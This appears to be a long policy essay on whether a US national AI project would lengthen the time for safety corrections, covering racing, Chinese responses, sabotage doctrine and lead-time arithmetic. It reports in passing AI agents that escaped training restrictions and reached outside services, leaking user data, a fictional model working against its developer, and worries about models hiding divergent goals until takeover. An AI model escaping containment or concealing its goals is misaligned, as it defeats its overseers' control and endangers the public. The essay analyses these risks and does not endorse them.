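Two dozen sources can show that there is a serious dispute, but not how many employees take each side, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Anonymous staff are not the only ones to raise the general concern, since in September Anthropic's head of alignment had publicly quoted Amodei's warning that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. The allegation about profits is harder to check. The autumn delays are some evidence against it, but nobody outside the companies can know how much longer they would have been without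 competitors.

### Would teams inside the project still race?

If profit is the problem, a publicly funded project looks like a good solution. In their Forethought note, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson agree that a single project would probably reduce racing among Western developers. But they suspect the reduction might be small, because some competition would continue inside the project and separate companies could also race with some restraint.

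Teams within a project could compete for computing power, promotion, or the right to train the next flagship model. A team with a promising method might play down a fault if reporting it meant that another team would get the machines. A government worried about slow progress might also create competition deliberately. The US government did this with nuclear weapons in 1952, when it opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, partly to compete with Los Alamos.

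Still, rival teams within one project would be easier to restrain than rival companies. They would have the same leaders, who could order all of them to stop, and a team that lost would not go out of business. The leaders could also reward teams for finding and reporting problems, for instance with extra computing time. None of this would happen automatically, but rival companies can't do it for one another.

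Forethought also objects that critics of corporate racing often compare a single project with unregulated companies. A better comparison may be with companies that need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. Under such a rule, waiting would not put a company behind its domestic rivals, because they would have to wait too. In 2024, Forethought considered this kind of regulation fairly feasible but acknowledged that good rules are hard to write in such a young field.

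Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for industry-wide limits on AI models and suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared metric (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He concedes that perplexity is hard to compare across laboratories and misses some of the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning (凤凰网). A single project could make comparison easier by testing all its models on the same data, but it would still need a better measure of what they could do. Several bills to regulate private developers are before Congress, but none is law.

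### What competition does for safety

Merging the companies would also remove the benefits of rivalry that Forethought describes, such as mutual scrutiny and published safety research. Some evidence suggests that companies do push each other to improve safety in a "race to the top". Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023, and that the principles behind these frameworks later informed legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

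Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, but Amodei runs Anthropic and the story supports its strategy. He also accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

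Competition probably works best for safeguards that are visible and require relatively little time or money. Anthropic's promise to match a rival's better safeguard applies only when the cost is comparable or lower, and does not necessarily require a delay. Rivals can copy a content filter without giving up their position, but a year's pause is much harder to copy, even though a difficult fault may take a long time to fix.

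Even so, scrutiny by rivals could be valuable. Amazon Web Services reportedly warned of the Fable 5 jailbreak, and its parent company, Amazon, develops its own models. Amazon is an imperfect example of a rival because it also invests in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models, but it may still have had more motive than Anthropic to expose the problem. A national project would have to create this motive artificially, for example by employing a separate team whose success depended on breaking the main team's models.

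### Developers outside the project

An American project would not automatically include foreign companies such as Mistral in France or DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Even Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so bringing in all its staff could require British cooperation. The government would also need some way to stop new American companies from training frontier models. Otherwise, researchers who disliked the project could leave and start their own company.

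Open-weight developers pose a particular problem because they can't make people who have downloaded a model install a corrected version or stop using the old one. If the project paused for a year and a foreign company released an open model with a catastrophic flaw eight months in, the world would have had only those eight months to prepare, however careful the project's leaders were. Rivalry with China could shorten this time further.

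Regulation of American companies has the same gap, but a project might widen it if it stopped selling its best models. Forethought points out that a single project would lack the usual commercial incentive to give people access. Businesses that wanted advanced AI could then buy it from foreign developers, whose extra revenue would help them catch up. The project could avoid some of this by letting private companies adapt and sell its models, but that would bring back some pressure to release quickly.

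### Releasing models and using them internally

In a company, the same product plans often drive both the pressure to build a model and the pressure to release it, so the two are easy to confuse. A project funded by Congress would not need subscription revenue, so it could keep a finished model from the public until testers were satisfied. Government agencies might still demand early access, but they would be fewer than a company's customers and could not switch to a domestic rival.

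Holding back a release does not prevent harm during training or testing. In one of the incidents before OpenAI's pause, an agent doing a search task during training exploited a gap in its internet restrictions and reached public chatbot services, which led to a leak of users' images. Another, in July, involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI said the July incident had shown that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI's framework already requires safeguards during development for models at its highest risk level, "Critical", and before deployment for those at the level below, "High".

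The strongest reason to keep building may be that each model can help produce the next. Mowshowitz describes this as Anthropic's core business plan and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A national project would not face those domestic rivals, but it could use the same method to speed up, probably with more computing power. If Congress had created it to reach AGI, the project's leaders might see a powerful internal model mainly as a way to get there sooner. The correction window could then keep shrinking even if much of the commercial pressure disappeared.

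Anthropic has begun to treat the speed of research as a separate problem from deployment. Its October roadmap suggested that rules on deploying dangerous models might also need to cover the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Anthropic then adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period for research that expands AI capabilities, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) reports that the company favours a legal restriction of up to 90 days. A national project could impose a similar wait on all its teams without losing customers. Its leaders would need to apply the wait to internal research, because a rule about public release would not slow the fastest part of development.

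A project that released fewer models would also learn less from the public. Users try things that testers don't think of, and some faults appear only when very large numbers of people use a model. If the project kept its models internal, it would need more testers, including outside evaluators, to find those faults as early as public users would.

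## Would a US project speed up the race with China?

A US national project could leave developers less time for safety work if China responded by speeding up, even if the project ended most of the rivalry between American companies. China could pool its own AI companies' resources, try harder to steal American models, or try to slow the American project down. No US government has declared such a project, so the evidence is mostly strategic reasoning and China's actions so far.

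### How China could respond

China's most direct response to a US project would be to pool its own resources. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu now compete with one another, and the government could order them to work together. Hadshar and Davidson suggest in their Forethought note that China might even centralize faster than the United States. Suppose the US is 12 months ahead. If pooling saves American developers four months and Chinese developers six, the lead shrinks to 10 months. Both countries also reach dangerous models sooner, which can shorten the correction window even when the lead stays the same.

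The effect on theft is harder to predict, because tighter defences might only offset the stronger and earlier attacks that a single project would attract. Hadshar and Davidson think better security would do more to stop less capable thieves than to stop China, which is highly skilled and would have an even stronger motive to steal the models.

China could also try to delay the project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. A blockade could start a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war.

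Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralizing US AI development would intensify the race with China. They could be wrong if China lacks the computing power to compete, or if the US merges its companies unusually efficiently. In either case the US lead would grow and there would be less reason to rush.

### Why the case for racing may defeat itself

People who want the US to race usually believe that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this for the sake of argument and ask what a rival who believed it too would do. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

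1. Superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For this to be true, its abilities must grow very suddenly, or other states would catch up or intervene, and it must be able to overcome nuclear deterrence.
2. States understand this, act rationally and care above all about survival.
3. Each state therefore has reason to see a rival's project as a threat to its existence, and to copy it or stop it.
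4. A system that could defeat the strongest armies would be catastrophic if it escaped control. Sudden growth would also leave its developers very little time to make their safeguards work.
5. Even if they kept control, a few people would hold power that Congress, the courts and voters might be unable to check.
6. Both states would therefore be better off if neither built it.

The third step creates a dilemma for the US. China can keep up by stealing if it can spy on the project, but it may attack before the Americans finish if it can't.

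Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack. First, China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the US would have nobody to race against. Second, the US might hide its progress, but the energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' activity of an enormous project would reveal it. Third, China might expect to win, but that would require a very close race, which would leave no time for safety.

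Aschenbrenner's plan has a serious problem. It relies on a comfortable US lead to leave time for safety work, but on his own assumptions, a larger lead gives China more reason to attack.

A lot depends on the first premise. If AI improves gradually, other states can probably keep up, and Katzke and Futerman accept that no one would then gain a decisive advantage. That would weaken China's reason to attack, but also the US's reason to race. Someone who gives the premise only a 20% chance might still want a national project as insurance. But a Chinese official who gave it the same chance might want to sabotage that project for the same reason.

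History supports the prediction of theft more than the prediction of attack. Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but it did not strike, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Two cases can't settle the matter, especially since the Soviet Union and the United States were allies for most of the Manhattan Project. But they suggest that a state can decide war is worse than letting a rival build a decisive weapon.

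### Could both sides hold back?

Many supporters of racing think restraint is impossible because each country would cheat, which would make the race a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma (the assurance game described earlier), in which each side will wait if it trusts the other to wait.

They illustrate this with made-up payoffs. If both countries hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the other country holds back. The expected payoffs are:

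Holding back: 10p

Racing: 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

Holding back is better when 10p is greater than 1 + p, that is, when p is above 1/9, or about 11%. On these numbers, even quite unreliable inspections could be enough for both countries to wait.

The threshold depends heavily on how bad it is to be left behind, though. If the country that waits alone gets −20 instead of 0, holding back is worth 10p − 20(1 − p), and p must be above about 72%. The first premise implies that being left behind would be terrible, so the higher figure may be closer to what a worried government would demand. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a race might end in war or loss of control, which would make racing terrible too and lower the threshold.

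They also describe a case in which a government would rationally gamble with human survival. The US expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it expects a 20% chance that China will build it, with equally bad results for the US, so the US builds. But the example leaves out war. If building also carried an independent 15% chance of provoking a ruinous Chinese attack, the total risk would be 23.5%, and waiting would be safer.

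Agreements also depend on verification. Inspectors must be able to confirm that a country is complying without learning its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic because a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres, which can be found by satellite. They concede that verification would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Companies also use the same data centres, and often the same models, for both commercial products and research, and inspectors can't distinguish these uses from satellite images.

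### Sabotage and a visible project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also fear a rival's reaction but expect it to produce a kind of stability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let another gain a monopoly on superintelligence, because a rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states would therefore disable the project first.

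Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could begin by spying on a project and then secretly tamper with its training data, model or chips. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling or power systems, bomb the data centre, or threaten things unrelated to AI. They doubt that bombing would be necessary.

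They also doubt that the US could protect itself. Data centres above ground can't currently be defended against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could strike during construction, and insiders and hackers would remain a threat afterwards.

Hendrycks and colleagues therefore strongly oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They picture a compound in the American desert, in plain view of satellites, where many of the top researchers would necessarily be Chinese nationals. China would act against such a project before it finished. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that companies are already financing efforts to build superintelligence, so sabotage is a danger even without a national project. Merging these efforts into one project would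 add an official declaration of intent and reduce the number of sites an attacker would need to hit.

Sabotage would have mixed effects on safety iteration time. An attack that destroyed a data centre might lengthen the correction window by delaying stronger models. Covert tampering could make each correction round longer. Training is unpredictable even without interference, so researchers who found a strange fault would have to work out whether their own methods or a foreign intelligence service had caused it. Leaders who expected an attack shortly before completion might also rush to finish before China noticed their progress, and might cut safety tests to do so.

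The threat of sabotage alone might slow everyone down. Barnett and Scher also think sabotage could become the default between rivals, and that states might restrain themselves to avoid provoking it. But deterrence needs a line that both sides can recognise. A breakthrough in automated AI research would be harder to identify than a missile launch, because it might happen inside a data centre with no visible change from outside. China could strike too late, or attack a project that was nowhere near superintelligence. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the critics cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, set out changes that MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

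Hendrycks and colleagues propose some remedies, including inspections, clear warnings about what would trigger each kind of attack, and data centres far from cities. They doubt that a voluntary halt would work, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid. Katzke and Futerman think a shared understanding of the danger could achieve much of what Hendrycks and colleagues expect from threats. Both positions count against a project that publicly aims at dominance.

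### Is the race already under way?

Aschenbrenner and the Harris brothers of Gladstone AI would answer that the US can't start a race that has already begun. On their view, if Chinese intelligence is already stealing from American laboratories, holding back a national project won't stop the theft and will only leave the laboratories easier to steal from.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the accusation is right, the companies were working hard to learn from American models without a US national project to provoke them.

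But distilling a model is different from stealing it. Distillation is a common technique and is not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. It requires access to the model's answers, so a national project that kept its best models internal would prevent others from distilling them. China might then put more effort into stealing the models themselves.

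Aschenbrenner's reply, like the rest of his case, supports better security more strongly than it supports a merger, because a rival that is already competing and stealing can still compete harder and steal more.

### Was China racing towards AGI?

In 2024 the commission called for a national programme partly on the grounds that China was racing towards AGI, a claim Commissioner Helberg repeated to Reuters. The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the 793-page report for evidence of this and found none. The report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in connection with its recommendation that the US race to build it.

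Lovely also looked at China's stated aims. A 2017 government plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth 1 trillion yuan, or about $190 billion in 2024 dollars. One market forecast put the American AI industry at $224 billion in that year. Lovely concluded that the plan described ordinary industrial growth, far smaller than one would expect from a country planning to build AGI.

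Lovely also found that the commission referred to a non-existent product called "ChatGPT-3" and described OpenAI as a model. These mistakes suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge had checked the text, though they don't show that the commission's view of China was wrong. Lovely compared the situation to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the US. In fact, the Soviet Union had four and the US had dozens.

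His criticism of the report is strong, but we learn less from it about China. A public plan from 2017 is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted seven years later, and Lovely did not claim to have proved that they weren't pursuing AGI. The commissioners may also have known things they couldn't publish. Still, they needed to show that China had started a race if they wanted Congress to start one in response.

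### What Chinese writers and officials said in 2026

By 2026 Chinese companies were much closer to the frontier. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理*, an essay for a Beijing reading society, describes a steadily narrowing gap and notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, ranked fourth overall among 189 models. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all released their leading models with open weights. It would be odd for China to allow this if it were secretly preparing a single national project to dominate the world, though its policy could change.

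Zhou also discusses growing state control in the US as part of a wider trend of governments intervening in AI. He mentions the talks about giving the government a 5% stake in leading AI companies and the $500 billion Stargate plan for data centres. He sees a deep contradiction in Washington's approach, because the armed forces reportedly used AI to select targets in Iran while the Pentagon was labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. His tone is critical but not alarmed, perhaps because equity stakes and data centres are still a long way from a merged military project.

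Chinese concern about losing control of AI also became more prominent. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* by Qing Yuan (2026). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, might produce unintended goals and could even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan adds that no country can deal with such risks alone.

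In the same essay, Qing Yuan complains that certain countries treat AI as a security matter, impose repeated export controls and form exclusive clubs. Qing Yuan says this has damaged trust between the great powers and obstructed cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. An American project aimed at superiority over China would be a clear example of what Qing Yuan objects to.

The warning is not a promise to slow down. *Qiushi*'s extract from the essay recommends firm safety limits but also room for industry to experiment. It suggests that countries begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health. In early November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Such rules might make Chinese developers more careful, but China could adopt them and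 still run a very fast national programme.

The concern also predates November. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote on *Qiushi*'s website, in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, that loss of control was a real risk. The article blamed America's market-led approach for giving safety too little attention, and said that countries should respond with better governance and keep developing AI.

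Chinese officials have also objected to the idea of a race. In June, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that rivalry between major powers should not dominate AI, according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that in September her ministry rejected Amodei's call for the US to curb China's AI capabilities. Governments rarely admit in public to racing, so these statements are weak evidence of what China would do, but better evidence of how it would describe an American project to other countries.

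### Talks on AI risk

The two governments began to discuss the danger directly in September 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The proposal did not cover chip export controls. China's commerce ministry then confirmed that the countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

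President Xi visited Washington later that week and said AI must always remain under human control. The White House announced a channel for discussing AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) also quotes President Trump telling reporters earlier that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins." The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

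The White House said the US and China had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

In November Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep people in control of them (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later neither government had announced who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi repeated his call for human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects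 global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

A working channel between the two countries could help them correct faults in their models. If a Chinese laboratory learned that a certain kind of model had escaped its test environment in California, it could look for the same fault in its own models before they became more dangerous. The channel would not limit how fast either country builds models. It would also require each side to admit embarrassing failures to a rival, and a declared race for dominance would probably make both less willing to do so.

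### How to recognise a response

If Chinese AI improved quickly after the US announced a national project, the project would not necessarily be the cause, because Chinese AI was already improving quickly. DeepSeek previewed its R1 reasoning model on 20 November 2024, one day after the commission published its recommendation, and released the full version two months later. DeepSeek must have begun work on R1 well before the recommendation, so the timing isn't evidence that R1 was a response to it.

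Some developments would be more informative than a strong new model:

| Development | Probably an existing trend if | More likely a response if |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies merge | Weaker companies run out of money | The state moves chips and researchers from the leading companies into one effort |
| Fewer open-weight releases | One company wants to charge for its best model | The leading companies all stop publishing weights soon after the US announcement |
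| More theft | Companies go on distilling models that are on sale | Spies concentrate on the project's staff, models and training, while their attacks on other American industries stay level |
| Talks break down | The governments quarrel over tariffs or chips | China withdraws from the incident channel and cites the project |

A real Chinese response to a US project might appear only after a delay, because training plans and data centres take months or years to change. Analysts would need to record the pace of Chinese releases, chip purchases and known intrusions before the project was announced, so that they could compare it with the pace afterwards.

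A faster race could also lead to a US project, rather than result from one. The US government would be most likely to declare a national project after a shock, such as a Chinese model overtaking the best American ones. In that case, China would have sped up before the project existed, and each government could blame the other for starting the race.

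## Would a larger US lead be spent on safety?

A national project could leave more time for safety work, even if it made China hurry, provided it got far enough ahead and its leaders then waited. Researchers often call using up a lead in this way "burning" it. A country a year ahead of its only serious rival could perhaps stop for six months, which a company three weeks ahead of its rivals could hardly do.

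The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The government pools the computing power and researchers that several companies now hold separately.
2. The pooled project improves its models faster than any one company could, so the US lead over China grows.
3. The project stops just short of building a model that could do irreversible harm.
4. It spends the lead on safety work, using most of the country's computers and its own strongest models.

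The extra time a larger lead could give safety researchers is probably the best safety argument for a national project, because they would spend it on models only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones. Some serious faults may not appear in anything weaker. Researchers could also use these models as assistants, and thousands of copies might look for the causes of faults and test fixes much faster than people can.

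### How long a lead would be enough?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, sorts strategies for developing AGI into lettered plans. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Marsh on the group's blog, describes Plan B, in which the US government takes the danger seriously but has no strong agreement with China. The government works with AI projects willing to cooperate and sabotages those that aren't, including Chinese ones. Once it has a lead of at least a year, it builds the most capable AGI that people can still control and uses it for alignment research, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Plan B doesn't strictly require a merger, but a national project is an obvious way to carry it out.

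*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) uses similar labels and assigns times to them. The last column of this table converts those times into correction rounds of three months each.

| Plan | Who is prepared to act | Time for safety work | Complete rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, in close cooperation | 10 years | 40 |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | 4–12 |
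| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | 0–3 |
| D | A small team inside a company | No secured lead | – |
| E | Almost nobody | None | – |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These figures are one researcher's judgments, and there are no past cases to check them against.

The table's estimate of one to three years for Plan B assumes a government that wants to spend its lead on safety, because Greenblatt orders the plans by political will. A government that merged the AI companies without caring about alignment would have something closer to Plan D with more computers. Greenblatt concludes that people should mostly work on improving Plans C and D, which depend heavily on the leaders and staff of AI companies.

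Even a year may be too short to make superintelligence safe. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said it would probably take longer. He expects developers to have to halt several times, and perhaps to restart some training with a different design. His main worry is that a model which understands its situation might realise that its goals differ from its developers' and conceal this until it no longer needs to. He thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research, but a few years might be if huge numbers of trustworthy AIs did it.

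Two of his colleagues, Larsen and Dean (2026), reached a similar view in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They propose capping the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they say is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to set up something more durable.

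The AI Futures Project therefore doesn't treat a US lead as its first choice. Its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, which Greenblatt co-wrote, recommends an international agreement that delays superintelligence until 2040. Marsh thinks that takeover, whether by AI or by a small group of people, would be at most half as likely under an agreement as under Plan B, in which the US spends its lead on safety. (According to SmarterX, that plan is now called Plan C.) But *AI 2040* gives its own plan, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of catastrophe even if the plan were followed. Anyone who accepts those estimates has good reason to care how well the second-best plan would work.

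### The slowdown in "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario, in April 2025. In one of its two endings, consolidation helps make a slowdown possible. OpenBrain, the leading American company, finds evidence that its strongest model is working against it. A Chinese competitor is only about two months behind, so OpenBrain has very little time to slow down before it loses its lead.

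OpenBrain restricts the model and brings in outside safety researchers. The White House uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the trailing American companies' AGI projects and move most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. With the added capacity, OpenBrain can abandon the suspect model, train more transparent ones and still stay ahead of China.

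The scenario explains how consolidation might help, but it isn't evidence that consolidation would. It assumes that the legal manoeuvre succeeds quickly, although lawyers disagree about how far the act reaches. It also assumes that the safety work succeeds in months, and Kokotajlo now says that a few months would probably not be enough. The ending isn't a happy one by the group's own standards either, because a small committee ends up controlling superintelligence.

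### How much would pooling speed things up?

Berg and Ho's *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, is the most detailed public estimate of what a project could do with the country's computers. They assumed that the government would consolidate private computing power and spend as large a share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at their peaks. They estimated that such a project could train a model with 2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations by the end of 2027, which is around 500 times the largest training run when they wrote and about two years ahead of the existing trend.

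Berg and Ho estimated this in two ways. First, spending the same share of the economy as the Apollo program did at its peak would come to about $244 billion a year today, and three years of that would buy enough chips for 1.2 × 10^29 operations in a 100-day run. Second, if the chipmaker Nvidia's American sales kept growing on trend, the country would have the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips, enough for about 3 × 10^29 operations. Those chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average, but Berg and Ho thought gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it.

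Pooling computing power accounts for only about half of the two years. It would give the project four to five times as much computing power as the largest single developer had. The computing power used in the biggest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so pooling is worth roughly one year. The other year comes from government money and priority access to supplies.

Nobody started such a project in 2025, so the 2027 date no longer applies. Government money would probably also add less now, since Anthropic's computing commitments alone exceed three years of spending at the Apollo rate, although the company will spread them over a longer period. Berg and Ho also warn that developers have to run a series of smaller experiments before a very large training run, and that these take time however many chips are available. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips.

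A more basic doubt is whether a project should want enormous training runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent growth in what models can do. He disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, a figure also reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The run that Berg and Ho imagined would be about 2,000 times larger.

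The word "most" in Anthropic's statement allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's very largest models having used more. Algorithms and computing power are also hard to separate. Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. A project with more chips would therefore gain more from the same method. In Davidson's made-up example, one method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient.

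Researchers also need computers to find better algorithms in the first place. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model, taken from Greenblatt, of how the two inputs combine:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

If pooling gave the same researchers four to five times the computing power, they would make progress about 1.9 to 2.1 times as fast. Adding the other companies' researchers would speed up progress further if they worked well together. The exponents behind this estimate are assumptions, so it is only rough.

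The same reasoning suggests that spending a lead on safety would involve moving computing power to safety research. Larsen and Dean give an example of a company that uses 64% of its computing power to make AI more capable and 4% for all other research, including safety. If a project moved 20 percentage points from the first use to the second, safety researchers could have up to six times as much computing power as before. If Tadepalli's formula also holds for safety work, they would make progress a little more than twice as fast. A project that stopped training new models but left its safety team with the old 4% would waste much of its lead.

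Kaplan's account gives less reason to expect a lead to last. Chips are hard to steal in large numbers, but a rival can copy an algorithm as soon as it learns how the algorithm works. If American models are ahead mainly because of better algorithms, one well-placed spy could cut the lead by months. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish adds that progress could accelerate as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. A rival that looked 12 months behind might then catch up in far less time.

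### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how a lead allows time for rounds of correction. Suppose testers can already see a fault in today's models that could do irreversible harm once models reach some level of ability. Separate American companies would reach that level in 18 months and would not wait. A pooled project would reach it in 12 months. A foreign rival, whose models have the same fault, would reach it in 24 months, or in 18 if the project provoked it into speeding up.

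The window closes as soon as anyone builds the dangerous model. For the project, its length is

T = the smaller of (D + w) and R

where D is the time the project needs to reach the dangerous level, w is how long its leaders then wait, and R is the time until the rival arrives. Dividing T by the length of a round, as before, gives the number of rounds. The last column below covers a project whose secrecy adds a month to each round.

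| Case | Window | 3-month rounds | 4-month rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies that do not wait | 18 months | 6 | – |
| Project that spends its whole lead | 24 months | 8 | 6 |
| Project that spends its whole lead against a provoked rival | 18 months | 6 | 4 |
| Project that does not wait | 12 months | 4 | 3 |

The project does better than the companies in only one of these cases, when it waits as long as it can, doesn't provoke the rival and keeps its rounds short. In that case, it would have to wait more than six months to come out ahead, though not the full 12. If it waited three months, it would complete five rounds, one fewer than the companies. With four-month rounds, it would have to use its entire lead just to match them.

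Speed alone adds no time for safety work, because reaching the dangerous level sooner does not delay the rival. If the separate companies could agree to wait until month 24, they would also get eight rounds.

Speed does give the project more practice on models just below the dangerous level. It would have such a model from month 12 and could complete four rounds on it before an unprovoked rival arrived. Companies that reached the same point in month 18 and then waited would complete only two. Against a provoked rival, the project would still complete two of these rounds, while companies that didn't wait would complete none. So although the totals in the table are equal at six rounds, the project would have an advantage if late rounds are worth more than early ones.

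AI assistants could make this advantage much larger. Suppose they halved the length of a round from month 12 onwards. A patient project with three-month rounds would then get 12 rounds in total against an unprovoked rival and 8 against a provoked one, so it would beat the companies either way. Plan B relies on something like this. But the assistants might share the fault they were supposed to find. If the fault were a tendency to deceive, people would have to check the assistants' work themselves, and the rounds might not get much shorter.

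The rival's arrival date isn't fixed, either. Theft could bring it forward even if the leaders were patient. But Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress mostly builds on American progress, so slowing down in the US would slow China as well. If he is right, a project that stopped in month 12 would delay the rival's arrival beyond month 24, and its lead would give it more time than it appeared to.

### Would the leaders wait?

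The leaders of a national project would probably have won their budget by warning Congress about a race, and they would then have to explain why they had slowed down. A large project can also continue after the reason for starting it is gone. The Manhattan Project began largely out of fear of a German bomb, but it continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. One case doesn't prove much, especially as the United States was still at war with Japan.

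In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner imagines officials in Washington growing sombre and frightened around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after discovering that China has infiltrated the leading AI laboratories. Such fear could persuade Congress to fund an AI project, but it would give officials little reason to hold back the finished model.

The leaders also wouldn't know how large their lead was. In the example, everyone knows that the rival will arrive in month 24. In reality, intelligence analysts might say that it could arrive any time between month 15 and month 30. A president determined not to lose would plan for month 15, which leaves three months to spend and five rounds in total. The project would then do worse than the separate companies, even if its leaders wanted to use every safe month and the rival didn't arrive until month 24.

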